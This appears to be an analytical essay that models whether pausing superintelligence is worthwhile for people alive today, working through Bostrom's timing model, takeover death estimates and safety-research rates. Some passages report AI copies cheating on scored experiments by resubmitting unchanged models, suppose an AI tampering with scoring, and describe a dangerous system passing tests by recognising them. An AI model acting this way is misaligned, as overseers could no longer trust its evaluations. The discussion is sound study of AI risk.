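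Greenblatt calls these notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. One commenter agreed with the structure of his argument but couldn't put the chance of AIs caring even a little about humans above 10% to 15%. John Clark Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. He argues that people facing boiling oceans would fight back, so an AI would either be defeated early or have to be willing to exterminate its opponents. His figures imply that a takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation.

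This disagreement matters when converting a forecast about AI into a launch risk. If the forecast is a 10% chance of takeover, P is 5% on Greenblatt's estimate and about 9% on Levin's. The disagreement matters much less for the now-or-never limit if a successful launch would bring 1,400 years of life. The table gives the highest chance of takeover at which launching still raises life expectancy.

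| What happens in a takeover | 1,400 years if launch succeeds | 60 years if launch succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 97% | 33% |
| Half die, and survivors live 40 more years | 99% | 50% |
| Half die, and survivors live as long as after a success | 100% | 67% |

Only the bottom row reaches 100%, and it requires an AI that has just killed four billion people to give the survivors excellent medical care. They might instead live under an AI that kept them in shelters and ignored what they wanted. Greenblatt notes that some could suffer fates as bad as death or worse, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is.

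Bostrom's formula can't represent such a fate because it allows only positive values for the quality of life. Suppose half of humanity died in a takeover and the other half lived for 1,400 years, each as bad as an ordinary year is good. The highest tolerable chance of takeover would then fall from 97% to 65%. If each year were ten times as bad as that, it would fall to 16%. Nobody has good evidence about how likely such lives are, but it would be a mistake to assume that everyone who survives a takeover is better off than the dead.

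Some readers of Bostrom's paper feared a similar outcome without any takeover, in which a few powerful people use a superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Another reader replied that servitude would have no economic purpose once machines did all work better than people, though this wouldn't stop rulers who enjoyed cruelty.

### A permanent ban or a temporary pause

The 97% limit comes from comparing an immediate launch with no launch ever. It therefore applies to a permanent ban, and to an open-ended treaty that outlasted everyone now alive. A temporary pause adds the option of launching later, when the risk may be lower.

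Suppose the launch risk is 50% today and a one-year pause would cut it to 40%. On Bostrom's figures, people can expect to live another 40 years if nobody ever launches superintelligence and 700 if someone launches it now. If they wait a year, about 2.5% of them die in the meantime, but average life expectancy rises to about 820 years. Pausing is therefore better than launching now, even though the 50% risk is far below 97%, the limit below which launching now is better than never launching.

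The now-or-never comparison is relevant if a temporary pause might become permanent, which Bostrom lists among the ways a pause could go wrong. In the example above, a 15% chance of that would cancel the whole benefit of waiting. But someone who opposes a one-year pause for this reason has to show that it might well become permanent, and the 97% limit is no evidence for that.

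## How long it is worth waiting

Anyone who prefers a temporary pause to both an immediate launch and a permanent ban has to say how long it should last. In Bostrom's surgery comparison, the patient can postpone the operation in the hope that surgeons will find a safer method, but her disease may kill her first.

### The timing model

Bostrom's timing model uses the same death rates as his now-or-never comparison, 2.5% a year before the launch (m0) and 1/1,400, or about 0.07%, after a successful one (m1). It adds a launch risk that falls over time. If the risk today is p0, it shrinks each year by a fraction g, the rate of safety progress. With g at 10%, a 50% risk falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. The mathematics is easier with the same rate in continuous form, r = −ln(1 − g), which is 0.105 when g is 10%. The launch risk after t years is then

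P(t) = p0 × e^(−rt).

A person alive today will live through some or all of the wait. If she is still alive at the end of it and the launch succeeds, she can expect another 1,400 years. Her life expectancy with a launch after t years is therefore

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − P(t))/m1.

The first term is the years she can expect to live during the wait. It cannot exceed 40, her life expectancy without superintelligence. In the second term, e^(−m0·t) is her chance of living until the launch, 1 − P(t) is the chance that the launch succeeds, and 1/m1 is the 1,400 years.

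To find out whether waiting a little longer helps, we differentiate E(t). Life expectancy is still rising as long as

rP > m0(1 − P) − m1.

The left side is the rate at which waiting lowers the launch risk. On the right, m0(1 − P) is the rate at which people who would have survived an immediate launch die during the wait. We subtract m1 because people also live during the wait, and a year of life is worth 1/1,400 of a successful outcome. That correction is small, so the rule is roughly to wait while the launch risk falls faster than people die.

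Solving for P gives the break-even risk, at which launching now and waiting slightly longer are equally good:

P* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

If the launch risk is above P*, people alive today gain by waiting. Once it drops to P*, they gain by launching. The best wait is the time the risk takes to get there:

t* = (1/r) × ln(p0/P*),

or zero if today's risk is already below P*.

A planner who followed this rule would keep postponing the launch only if safety work failed to make the expected progress or if the people she cared about changed. One reader of Bostrom's paper suspected that she would never launch, because if the best delay is three years today, it will be three years again next year, when she again considers only the people then alive. But the launch risk will have fallen by then, while the break-even risk will have stayed the same, so the best delay will be two years.

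### A 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year

Suppose launching today carries a 50% risk and g is 10%. The break-even risk is (0.025 − 0.0007)/(0.025 + 0.105), or about 18.6%. At first, waiting lowers the launch risk by about 5.3 percentage points a year, and deaths during the wait offset only about 1.2 points of that gain, so waiting is worthwhile. The best wait is ln(0.5/0.186)/0.105, or 9.4 years.

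| Wait | Launch risk | Share of today's people alive at launch | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 700 years |
| 1 year | 45% | 98% | 752 years |
| 5 years | 30% | 88% | 875 years |
| 9.4 years | 19% | 79% | 910 years |
| 15 years | 10% | 69% | 876 years |
| 20 years | 6% | 61% | 813 years |
| 30 years | 2% | 47% | 668 years |

With the best wait, a person alive today has a 64% chance of living until the launch and surviving it, compared with 50% if the launch happens today. But more than a fifth of the people alive today will have died by then, and the launch will still carry a 19% risk, which most people would hardly call safe. In the model, launching at that point is best because further progress would come too slowly to make up for the deaths during a longer wait.

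In this example, launching a few years before or after the best date lowers life expectancy only slightly. Waiting either five or fifteen years gives a life expectancy about 4% below the maximum, and any wait shorter than about 28 years is better than launching immediately. Someone who is unsure whether the ideal pause is five years or fifteen still has a strong reason to pause.

The reader who objected to the 97% bargain also calculated how much a small change in values can alter the wait. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait in the model is eight months. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, they should wait about 11 years, and they could still expect to live roughly another 1,000 years.

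### When progress is very slow or very fast

The table below gives the best wait for a range of starting risks and rates of safety progress, calculated from the formula.

| Yearly fall in risk (g) | Break-even risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 95% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
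| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

These waits match those in Bostrom's own table except in one case. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the version of his paper posted to an online forum gives 14.3 years. That is the correct wait for a starting risk of 80%, so the figure was probably copied from the neighboring column. For the 95% risk, the reader who reprogrammed the model also got about 31.4 years.

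Very slow and very fast progress in reducing the risk both shorten the wait that is worthwhile. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the first year of waiting lowers it by half a percentage point. But 2.5% of people die in that year, half of whom would have survived an immediate launch, so the delay loses more lives than it saves. If the risk instead falls by 90% a year, it is 5% after one year and 0.5% after two. Waiting is then very valuable, but a long wait is unnecessary because most of the risk is soon gone.

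The longest waits come from constant rates of progress between these extremes. With a 50% starting risk, the wait peaks at about 9.6 years, when g is between 7% and 8%. The maximum is about 3.3 years for a 20% starting risk and 1.6 years for a 10% starting risk. At 10%, waiting is worthwhile in the model only if the risk falls by about a fifth or more each year. On these inputs, someone who accepts the AI Impacts survey's median estimate would therefore never favor a pause longer than about a year and a half.

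Very high risks can justify much longer waits. With a 99% starting risk, the recommended wait in Bostrom's table is 58 years if the risk falls by 0.1% a year. If the risk never falls, the recommendation is never to launch. Bostrom says some of these inputs are perhaps unrealistically extreme, and he includes them to show the whole range of possibilities.

As in the now-or-never model, the length of life after a successful launch hardly matters once it is long. If survivors could live forever, the break-even risk with g at 10% would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%. But people would have less reason to hurry if success gave them only 20 extra years, or 60 instead of 40. The break-even risk would then be 6%, and the best wait for a 50% starting risk would be about 19.5 years.

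### The model has too many people dying too soon

The death rate during the wait most needs checking. Bostrom sets it at a constant 2.5% a year, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, compared with the actual 62 million.

The average of 40 remaining years behind that rate is reasonable, but few people die young, and the death rate rises steeply in old age. Under a constant rate, a 20-year-old is as likely to die next year as an 80-year-old, so many deaths come too early. This made no difference to the now-or-never comparison, but the value of a short pause depends on how many people die while it lasts.

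Rough world death rates by age, applied to today's population, give the following shares. They exclude people born after the pause begins.

| Length of pause | Share of today's people dead by the end, at a constant 2.5% a year | Share dead with realistic death rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| 5 years | 12% | 3.8% |
| 10 years | 22% | 8% |
| 20 years | 39% | 17% |
| 30 years | 53% | 27% |

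The realistic shares are estimates and could be off by a percentage point or two for the longer pauses, partly because nobody knows how much ordinary medicine will improve. Assuming a constant death rate causes a far larger error, since it gives nearly three times as many deaths in the first ten years as the realistic estimates.

For a short pause, we can correct the model by replacing 2.5% with today's actual death rate of 0.75%. Bostrom doesn't do this, but the same formula applies. With g at 10%, the break-even risk becomes (0.0075 − 0.0007)/(0.0075 + 0.105), or about 6%, instead of 19%. At the lower death rate, fewer people die during the wait, so people alive today should wait for a safer launch. With g at 1%, the break-even risk falls from 69% to 39%, and with g at 50%, it falls from 3.4% to about 1%.

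A constant annual death rate of 0.75% would be badly wrong for a long pause, because it implies that people have an average of 133 more years to live. The realistic shares in the table above closely match a death rate that starts at 0.72% and grows by 2.4% a year as today's population ages. That rate passes 1% after about 14 years and reaches nearly 1.5% after 30. The break-even risk then rises during the pause, because more people die in each further year of waiting than in the year before.

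The next table applies this rising death rate to a launch risk that falls by 10% a year.

| Launch risk today | Best wait at a constant 2.5% | Best wait with a rising death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 4 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 9.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 17 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 22 years |

Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, and the correction preserves his general pattern. An early launch is still best when the risk is low, and waits of several decades remain rare. But the correction changes the recommended wait at levels of risk that many researchers consider plausible. At a 20% risk, the wait increases from less than a year to almost ten years.

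The case for waiting is much weaker if the launch risk starts at 10%. A four-year wait would raise life expectancy only from 1,260 years to about 1,273, a gain of 1%. If the risk fell by 5% a year instead of 10%, people alive today would do better to launch immediately. With a starting risk of 20%, the gain from waiting is about 90 years, so a pause would still be worthwhile if the risk fell somewhat more slowly.

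The correction also partly addresses a complaint from the reader who reprogrammed the model. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in the original version is after about nine years, when the remaining risk is still 32%. The reader found it horrifying to call this the best time. With realistic death rates, the best wait is about 20 years and the remaining risk is about 17%. That is much lower, but it would still be an extraordinary danger to impose on everyone.

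Other dangers could again weaken the case for waiting. Bostrom mentions the spread of bioweapons, autonomous weapons and conflict between states, all of which might get worse as AI approaches superintelligence. If they killed another 1% of people a year in expectation, the break-even risk for a short pause with g at 10% would rise from 6% to about 14%. Better medicine from other sources would lower the break-even risk, because fewer people would die during the pause.

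### How much safer the launch has to become

A government might know how long a proposed pause would last without knowing the rate of safety progress. It can then ask how much the pause must reduce the launch risk to be worthwhile. Let D be the share of today's people who die before the pause ends. Someone alive today has a better chance of surviving both the wait and the launch if

(1 − D) × (1 − risk after the pause) > 1 − risk today.

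The launch risk must therefore fall by at least

(1 − risk today) × D/(1 − D).

This rule counts only people's chances of surviving the launch. Including the years they live during the pause would make the required reductions somewhat smaller.

Percentage points by which a pause must lower the launch risk:

| Length of pause | 10% risk today | 25% risk today | 50% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
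| 5 years | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 years | 7.8 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| 20 years | Impossible | 15.4 | 10.2 |
| 30 years | Impossible | Impossible | 18.5 |

A one-year pause is easier to justify when the launch risk is high, because many of the people who die during the pause would have died in the launch anyway. With a 50% risk, the pause deprives only half of them of a long life.

If we consider only people alive today, some pauses are too long to be worthwhile however much progress researchers make. About 17% of them would die during a 20-year pause, so it would do more harm than good even if it eliminated a 10% risk. For the same reason, a 10% risk can't justify a pause of much more than 13 years, or a 1% risk a pause of much more than a year and a half.

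The extra year or two that Amodei wants would be much easier to justify. If the launch risk is 10% today, a two-year pause would have to lower it to about 8.7% to be worthwhile, a reduction of little more than an eighth. He thinks the time could greatly reduce the danger. How much a year of pausing would actually reduce the risk depends on what researchers could do with the time.

Opponents of pausing sometimes use an example in which the risk is far lower. Suppose AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone, and a ten-year pause would halve it. About 63 million people die each year now, and the number should reach about 74 million by 2035. At an average of 68 million deaths a year, the total over the pause would be 680 million, or 8.3% of everyone alive today. So 8.3% of people would die waiting for the risk to fall by one percentage point. Even if a two-year pause could halve the risk, the deaths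 in those two years would still outweigh the benefit.

The total of 680 million includes some children born after the pause begins. A strict person-affecting standard would exclude them, so the proper figure is closer to 8%, but this hardly changes the comparison. The 2% starting risk matters much more, because it is so low that a ten-year pause would not be worthwhile even if it made superintelligence perfectly safe. If the risk were 20% and the pause halved it, the benefit would be ten percentage points, more than the seven or so needed to make up for the deaths. With realistic death rates, a ten-year pause that halves the launch risk is worthwhile for people alive today if the risk starts above about 15%.

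### What people would accept for an earlier launch

How long to wait also depends on whose survival the planner wants to protect. In a footnote, Bostrom summarizes a simpler model that Binder published in 2021. It has two dangers, the background danger humanity faces each year without superintelligence and the one-off danger of launching it. Under this model, the planner should launch once the proportional yearly gain in the chance of success has fallen to the background danger. If the background danger is m a year and the launch risk falls at a proportional rate of r a year, the break-even launch risk is m/(m + r).

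Bostrom's formula gives the same result when people who survive the launch live forever. The two models differ mainly in what counts as background danger. For people alive today, it includes cancer and heart disease, which don't threaten humanity with extinction. If humanity's yearly risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1% and g is 10%, the break-even risk is about 1%, compared with 6% for a planner who cares about people alive today. At that rate of progress, the launch risk would take more than 17 years to fall from 6% to 1%. During those years, the planner who cares about people alive today would want to launch, while one who cares about humanity's survival would want to wait.

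People who debate pausing have also stated directly how much extra risk they would accept to have superintelligence a year sooner, and their answers range from 0.002 to about 1 percentage point. The deaths of people alive today would justify accepting roughly 0.4 to 0.8 points of extra risk for each year of a pause of up to ten years, depending on the launch risk.

The lowest figure reflects a longtermist view, on which a year of ordinary deaths is a small loss compared with extinction. But even a longtermist might accept 0.1 points a year if a long delay were itself dangerous. For example, a war or pandemic during the pause might leave less careful developers in control of superintelligence.

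Others arrive at 0.1 points because they think most people care much more about children growing up than about old people living to 130. If so, counting every death equally exaggerates how much the public wants an earlier launch. Those who favor a figure closer to 1 point reply that people spend enormous sums on healthcare, much of it for the old, and would eagerly buy treatments for aging if they worked. Healthcare spending is good evidence that people want to live longer, but we can't infer from it what risk of killing everyone they would accept to do so.

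Governments might be more cautious than either group. One suggestion is that no government would knowingly accept a 0.1% chance of extinction to get superintelligence a year sooner, and that the most it would accept is closer to 0.01%. Yet governments have tolerated large nuclear risks that they could have reduced by making some sacrifices. They may also judge the same trade differently depending on how it is framed. A politician who would refuse to add 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk to get superintelligence a year sooner might also refuse to delay it by a year to reduce the risk by the same amount.

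A further objection is that accepting a 1% risk for each year saved would be disastrous as a lasting policy. After 100 such gambles, there would be a 63% chance that everyone had been killed. The objection is sound if developers keep releasing dangerous new systems and accept a fresh risk with each one. In the timing model, however, people face the launch risk only once, and a successful launch ends the danger. If the choice were between launching today and in 30 years, a 1% risk for each year saved would compound to about 26%. About 27% of people alive today would die during those 30 years, so the trade would be roughly even for today's population.

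## How much risk a year of pausing removes

The fourth premise of the argument against pausing is that a pause would lower the launch risk too little to make up for the people who die during it. In the timing model, whether this is true depends on g, the rate of safety progress. With a 10% launch risk, a four-year wait is best if g is 10%, but no wait is worthwhile if g is 5%, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

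To measure g directly, we would need to know the launch risk at two dates. Engineers learn how often a jet engine fails by running many engines, but nobody has launched a superintelligence, and a failed launch might leave nobody to learn from it. Surveys don't isolate g either, because AI Impacts' respondents were forecasting the whole future of AI, including how soon it would become powerful. Their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe doubled between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, despite another year of safety work, but that doesn't mean the work made AI more dangerous.

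A more useful survey would ask the same researchers every year how likely it is that a superintelligence launched that day would kill everyone. Successful predictions would be even better evidence. If safety researchers used one generation of models to predict which of their methods would fail on the next, and got better at it each time, we would have some reason to think their knowledge would carry over to superintelligence, though the jump to superintelligence might be much larger than any before it.

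*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) gives reasons why progress in safety research could slow down or speed up. Researchers may solve the easiest problems first and then struggle with the rest. But the number of researchers is growing, and as superintelligence gets closer, they can be more confident that the models they study resemble it.

### Guesses about what more time would achieve

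McAleese guesses that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this risk by about one percentage point. At that rate, eliminating the risk would take about 50 years.

If he is right, people alive today should want a very long pause. With a 50% risk, a one-year pause needs to lower the risk by only 0.4 percentage points to be worthwhile. With realistic death rates, the best wait would be about 27 years, which would leave a 23% risk. If each year of pausing instead removed a fixed share of the remaining risk, the best wait would be about 19 years.

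McAleese calls his estimates very uncertain and hopes only to be within a factor of ten. That is accurate enough for his purpose, comparing AI with dangers such as asteroids that are thousands of times less likely, but not for deciding whether to pause. If researchers made progress a tenth as fast as he estimates, even a one-year pause would cause more deaths than it prevented, while at ten times the speed they would remove the whole risk in five years.

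In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates the chance of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, where the political will to prevent one is strongest, and at 75% under Plan E, where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Under Plan D, a small team inside an AI company works on safety with limited computing power and little support from anyone else.

Greenblatt separately estimates that a takeover would kill about half of humanity, so these figures imply launch risks of roughly 4% and 38%. To justify a 30-year pause, a 38% risk would need to fall by about 23 percentage points, and the difference here is 34. But a pause alone wouldn't produce that difference. A world willing to carry out Plan A would probably also spend far more on safety and monitor its AI systems more carefully. Greenblatt's estimates therefore combine the effects of more time and more effort,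 and much of that effort could happen without a pause.

### Safety research by AI systems

Safety research could speed up a great deal if AI systems did most of it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this by asking Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in smaller models, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and helping with disguised harmful requests.

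For each fault, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, wrote up a method, trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score from a separate program. It then tried again, using what the other copies had found. The copies never saw the test questions and couldn't train the small model to imitate a stronger one.

The best method for each fault beat the untrained model on a separate test that Claude hadn't been optimizing for. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising ideas for seven of the faults. Claude's best method beat their best idea in all seven cases, after 6.4 hours on average. Claude cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150.

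The comparison favored Claude, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and Claude's winning method was the best of about 150 attempts, so its score may have been partly luck.

In another experiment, a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, worked for 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 and raised its score in a safety audit to 65%. The version Anthropic released after its full safety training scored 72%. This experiment is closer to what developers would need during a pause, when they would use existing models to make a more capable successor safe.

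These results are a poor guide to g because the tests cover known faults that a program can score. In about two days, Claude closed 23% to 29% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one on the tendency to agree with users' false beliefs. If launch risk fell that fast, a 50% risk would drop below 3% in three weeks. But launch risk may come mostly from faults that nobody has thought to test for, or that appear only when a very capable system works on its own for days. Chen and colleagues warn that such faults could take many long experiments to study, so alignment might improve more slowly than capability.

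Automated research could also produce convincing answers that are wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this could happen even if the AI systems doing the research weren't trying to sabotage it. Many important questions about alignment have no clear test, and people and AI systems might overlook the same errors. Developers would then be confident that a dangerous system was safe. A government that believed a pause had cut the risk from 20% to 5% might go ahead with a launch when the true risk was still 15%.

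Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of Claude's 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Usually a copy of Claude had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the copies weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and an AI that tried harder to cheat might tamper with the scoring itself.

The experiments strengthen the case for pausing in one respect, because automated safety research of this kind could continue throughout a pause. Most of them needed only a single chip for half an hour at a time, so a halt to training larger models wouldn't have prevented them.

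We can learn much less about g from companies' own pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their work for a few weeks in 2026, but even if g were 10%, three weeks would lower a 10% launch risk by only 0.06 percentage points, which is far too little to detect. A company might repair a particular fault in that time and confirm the repair worked, yet still not know how dangerous a future superintelligence would be. Companies also tend to pause when they have just found something to fix, so we would probably overestimate what a longer pause could achieve if we judged by the speed of those repairs.

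### Pausing once there is a system to study

So far g has been the same every year. Bostrom thinks g would change once developers had a system they could launch as a superintelligence. Researchers could then run that system under tight restrictions, look for faults while slowly increasing its abilities, and use it to help with the research. He expects rapid progress that slows as they solve the easier problems.

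He divides the time after the system exists into four stages. The last column shows how his rates would change a launch risk that was 50% when the system was ready.

| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast progress | 3.6 months | 70% | 35% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Moderate progress | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 20% or 15% |
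| Very slow progress | No limit | 2% | Halves every 34 years |

Bostrom then calculates how long to pause once the system is ready. These are some of his results for the case in which risk falls by 5% a year both beforehand and in the stage of moderate progress:

| When the system is ready | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
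| In 5 years | 3.6 months | 9 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| In 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | No pause | 3.6 months | 11 months | 1.3 years |

Many of the recommended pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because those are the points at which Bostrom assumes progress slows. If the stage of fast progress lasted three years instead of one, many of the pauses would be longer. He gives sensible reasons to expect a burst of progress, but no data on how long it would last or how much it would achieve.

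Bostrom also considers a planner who can speed up development as well as pause it. Suppose the system would normally take 20 years to build, and launching it today would carry a risk of 20% or 50%. In his model, the best plan is to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, almost 19 years ahead of schedule. If the risk is 80%, the best launch date is about seven years from now. Building the system sooner brings forward the period of fastest safety progress, and more of the people alive today would live to benefit.

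Nobody can build the system immediately, and Bostrom expects the length of the final pause to be easier to influence than the date the system is ready. His calculation also uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, which is too high for the near future, and gives less weight to years of life further in the future. The next table uses realistic death rates and shows only the chance that a person alive today lives until the launch and survives it. The slow route takes 20 years, with risk falling by 5% a year, and ends with the pause that Bostrom recommends.

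| Plan | 20% risk today | 50% risk today |
|---|---|---|
| Build now, pause 1.3 years, launch | 89% | 73% |
| Build now, launch without a pause | 80% | 50% |
| Build in 20 years, pause briefly, launch | 79% | 74% |
| Build in 20 years, launch without a pause | 77% | 68% |

If the risk is 20%, speeding up still gives people alive today a better chance, even if the final pause never happens. If the risk is 50%, speeding up gains them nothing if the pause happens and is much worse than the slow route if it doesn't. In that case the best launch date would be about 12 years from now, which would give them a 77% chance. Anyone who wants to hurry now and pause later therefore needs to be fairly sure that the risk is moderate or that the pause will happen.

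### Launching when tests pass

A planner might also learn how dangerous the system is while waiting. In Bostrom's testing model, the planner thinks the launch risk when the system is first ready is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has lowered the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the launch risk at that moment, so a system with a 60% chance of killing everyone if launched has a 60% chance of failing the test.

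The planner starts with an average estimate of the risk of 50%. About ten weeks of safety work lower it to 40% by the first test. Passing the test lowers the estimate to 24%, and failing raises it to 64%. The planner keeps working until the estimate is low enough that further waiting isn't worth the deaths during the delay, then launches.

When the system is available immediately and later progress is slow, the testing policy makes the average wait 1.4 years if the true starting risk is 1%, but 8.9 years if it is 99%. A fixed pause is the same length in both cases. Across all starting risks, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about five years and lowers the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. If the stage of moderate progress is faster, testing instead shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years. The average risk at launch rises slightly, but fewer people die while waiting.

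These benefits are small, and a 21% risk at launch is very high. Bostrom attributes this to the tests in his model, which are infrequent and can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. Better tests would help more. Bostrom also assumes that a dangerous system won't hide its failures, but a real one might recognize a test and behave well until after the launch, in which case repeated passes would make the planner more confident without reducing the risk.

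Tests are also useless if nobody acts on the results. A company that has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on a system and has a rival close behind may find reasons to dismiss a failed test.

### The case for stopping earlier

Competition is the main reason to doubt that a late pause would happen. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive if the leading developer uses its lead for extra safety work. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he says that any lead a developer has today is a few months. That might be enough for the 3.6 months of very fast progress, which would lower a 50% risk to 35%, but probably not for the following year, which would lower it further to 26%.

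People who want to pause earlier argue that governments have to agree to a pause before anyone has a superintelligent system. Once a company is a few months from building one, it has the most to gain from refusing to stop, and its government may see stopping as surrender. Pausing earlier also avoids the risk that thieves or spies steal a finished system during the pause.

Political support could just as easily be stronger later, when the danger is easier to see. Bostrom worries that people would decide an early pause had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered more. Neither side has much evidence about how governments would behave in that situation.

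Another argument for pausing early is that alignment work may take decades. If risk falls by one percentage point a year, as McAleese guesses, there is no late period of fast progress to wait for, and a pause of a year or two at the end would hardly matter. But researchers might spend much of a long early pause on the wrong problems. McAleese notes that alignment experiments on one kind of AI may be of little use if superintelligence turns out to be another kind.

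One compromise is to stop just short of superintelligence. Developers would build AI systems about as good as the best human experts, keep them under tight control, and use them for perhaps ten years of safety and medical research before going further. Some people who are very worried about AI favor this even when counting only people alive today. About 8% of today's population would die in ten years, so with a 20% launch risk, the delay would have to lower the risk to about 13% to make up for those deaths. That requires a g of only about 4%, and less if the AI systems also prevented some of the deaths. But the developers would have to keep control of dangerous systems for all ten years, and any chance of failure counts against the delay.

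### What a pause could add to the risk

Even if safety work went well, a pause could create new dangers that offset some of the benefit. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, badly written rules could burden safety researchers with paperwork, and AI companies that felt under attack could play down the risks and sideline their own safety staff.

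The most obvious danger is that AI development would continue elsewhere. If only careful companies or cooperative countries paused, others could overtake them. Suppose a two-year pause would cut the launch risk from 10% to 5%, but there was a one-in-five chance that a reckless developer would launch first at a risk of 30%. The average risk would still be 10%, and people would have died during the delay. An exemption for national security could have a similar effect by moving the work into secret military projects.

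Supporters of a pause reply that this is a reason to include everyone. Only a few companies and countries can currently train the most advanced systems, and the huge data centers required are hard to hide. Bostrom describes a limited pause in which the United States and China suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centers are idle. Such a deal could still fail if one side cheated, or if a false accusation of cheating led to a conflict.

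If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause in AI training, developers could also make a sudden leap when training resumed, and society would have had no chance to get used to the systems in between. McAleese adds that cheaper hardware would let more groups build superintelligence, including small ones that couldn't afford a safety team. In the worst case, anyone with a personal computer could build it.

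One answer is to restrict chips and research on algorithms as well, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose. McAleese agrees that slower hardware progress might help, but expects it to be hard to achieve because chipmakers have strong reasons to keep going. Algorithms are even harder to control, since a researcher can have an idea anywhere. The danger from continued progress in chips and algorithms grows with the length of the pause, so it is a much stronger objection to a 20-year pause than to a two-year one.

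A temporary pause might also never end. Bostrom compares a government facing its planned launch date to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. The people in charge might usually be neither very old nor very ill, which would give them personal reasons to keep waiting, even after the people who first chose the delay have died. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but a single world authority would have no competitors.

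Even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent matters to people alive today if superintelligence would bring them very long lives. On Bostrom's figures for life expectancy, if a two-year pause cut the launch risk from 10% to 5%, a 4% chance of the pause becoming permanent would cancel the whole benefit. If the pause removed the risk completely, a 9% chance would be enough.

Supporters of a pause can reply that a treaty could expire on a fixed date unless governments voted to renew it, and that voters who wanted new medicines would press governments to let it expire. Those safeguards would work better for a short pause than for one that ended only when experts agreed that superintelligence was safe. A strict worldwide ban would do the most to stop reckless developers, but no country could continue development if the ban outlasted its purpose, and the power needed to enforce it could make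 governments more authoritarian.

Finally, during a pause, people could die in a war or pandemic that an aligned superintelligence might have prevented. McAleese uses estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Adding other new technologies brings the total from sources besides AI to roughly 8%, or a little under 0.1 percentage points a year. Including this in the timing model raises the break-even risk for a short pause from about 6% to just under 7% when g is 10%. The change is small because about 0.75% of people already die each year from ordinary causes.

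Ord's figures leave out disasters that would kill many people without threatening humanity's survival, such as a war that killed a billion. A war like that could also make countries less willing to cooperate on AI, which would raise the launch risk. McAleese proposes slowing the most dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, such as defenses against pandemics, an approach that doesn't require superintelligence.

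Some of these dangers, including the bioweapons and autonomous weapons that Bostrom fears, might come from AI just short of superintelligence. If such systems doubled the death rate in his model, the best pause for a 20% launch risk would fall from 1.3 years to under seven months. An early pause could prevent these systems from being built, but during a late one they would already be in use.

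## How much life earlier AI would save, and what a pause would leave untouched

The calculations so far assume that death rates drop as soon as superintelligence launches successfully. In practice, people would first have to test any medicines it invented, manufacture them and get them to eight billion patients. The second and third premises, that advanced AI would save many people alive today and that a pause would delay this, are matters of degree. If AI added twenty years to people's lives instead of a thousand, or if most new medicines kept arriving during a pause, people alive today would lose much less by waiting.

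### A century of medicine in ten years

The best-known forecast comes from Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that powerful AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He thought this could eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. The 5 to 10 years begin once AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which the models of 2024 were not.

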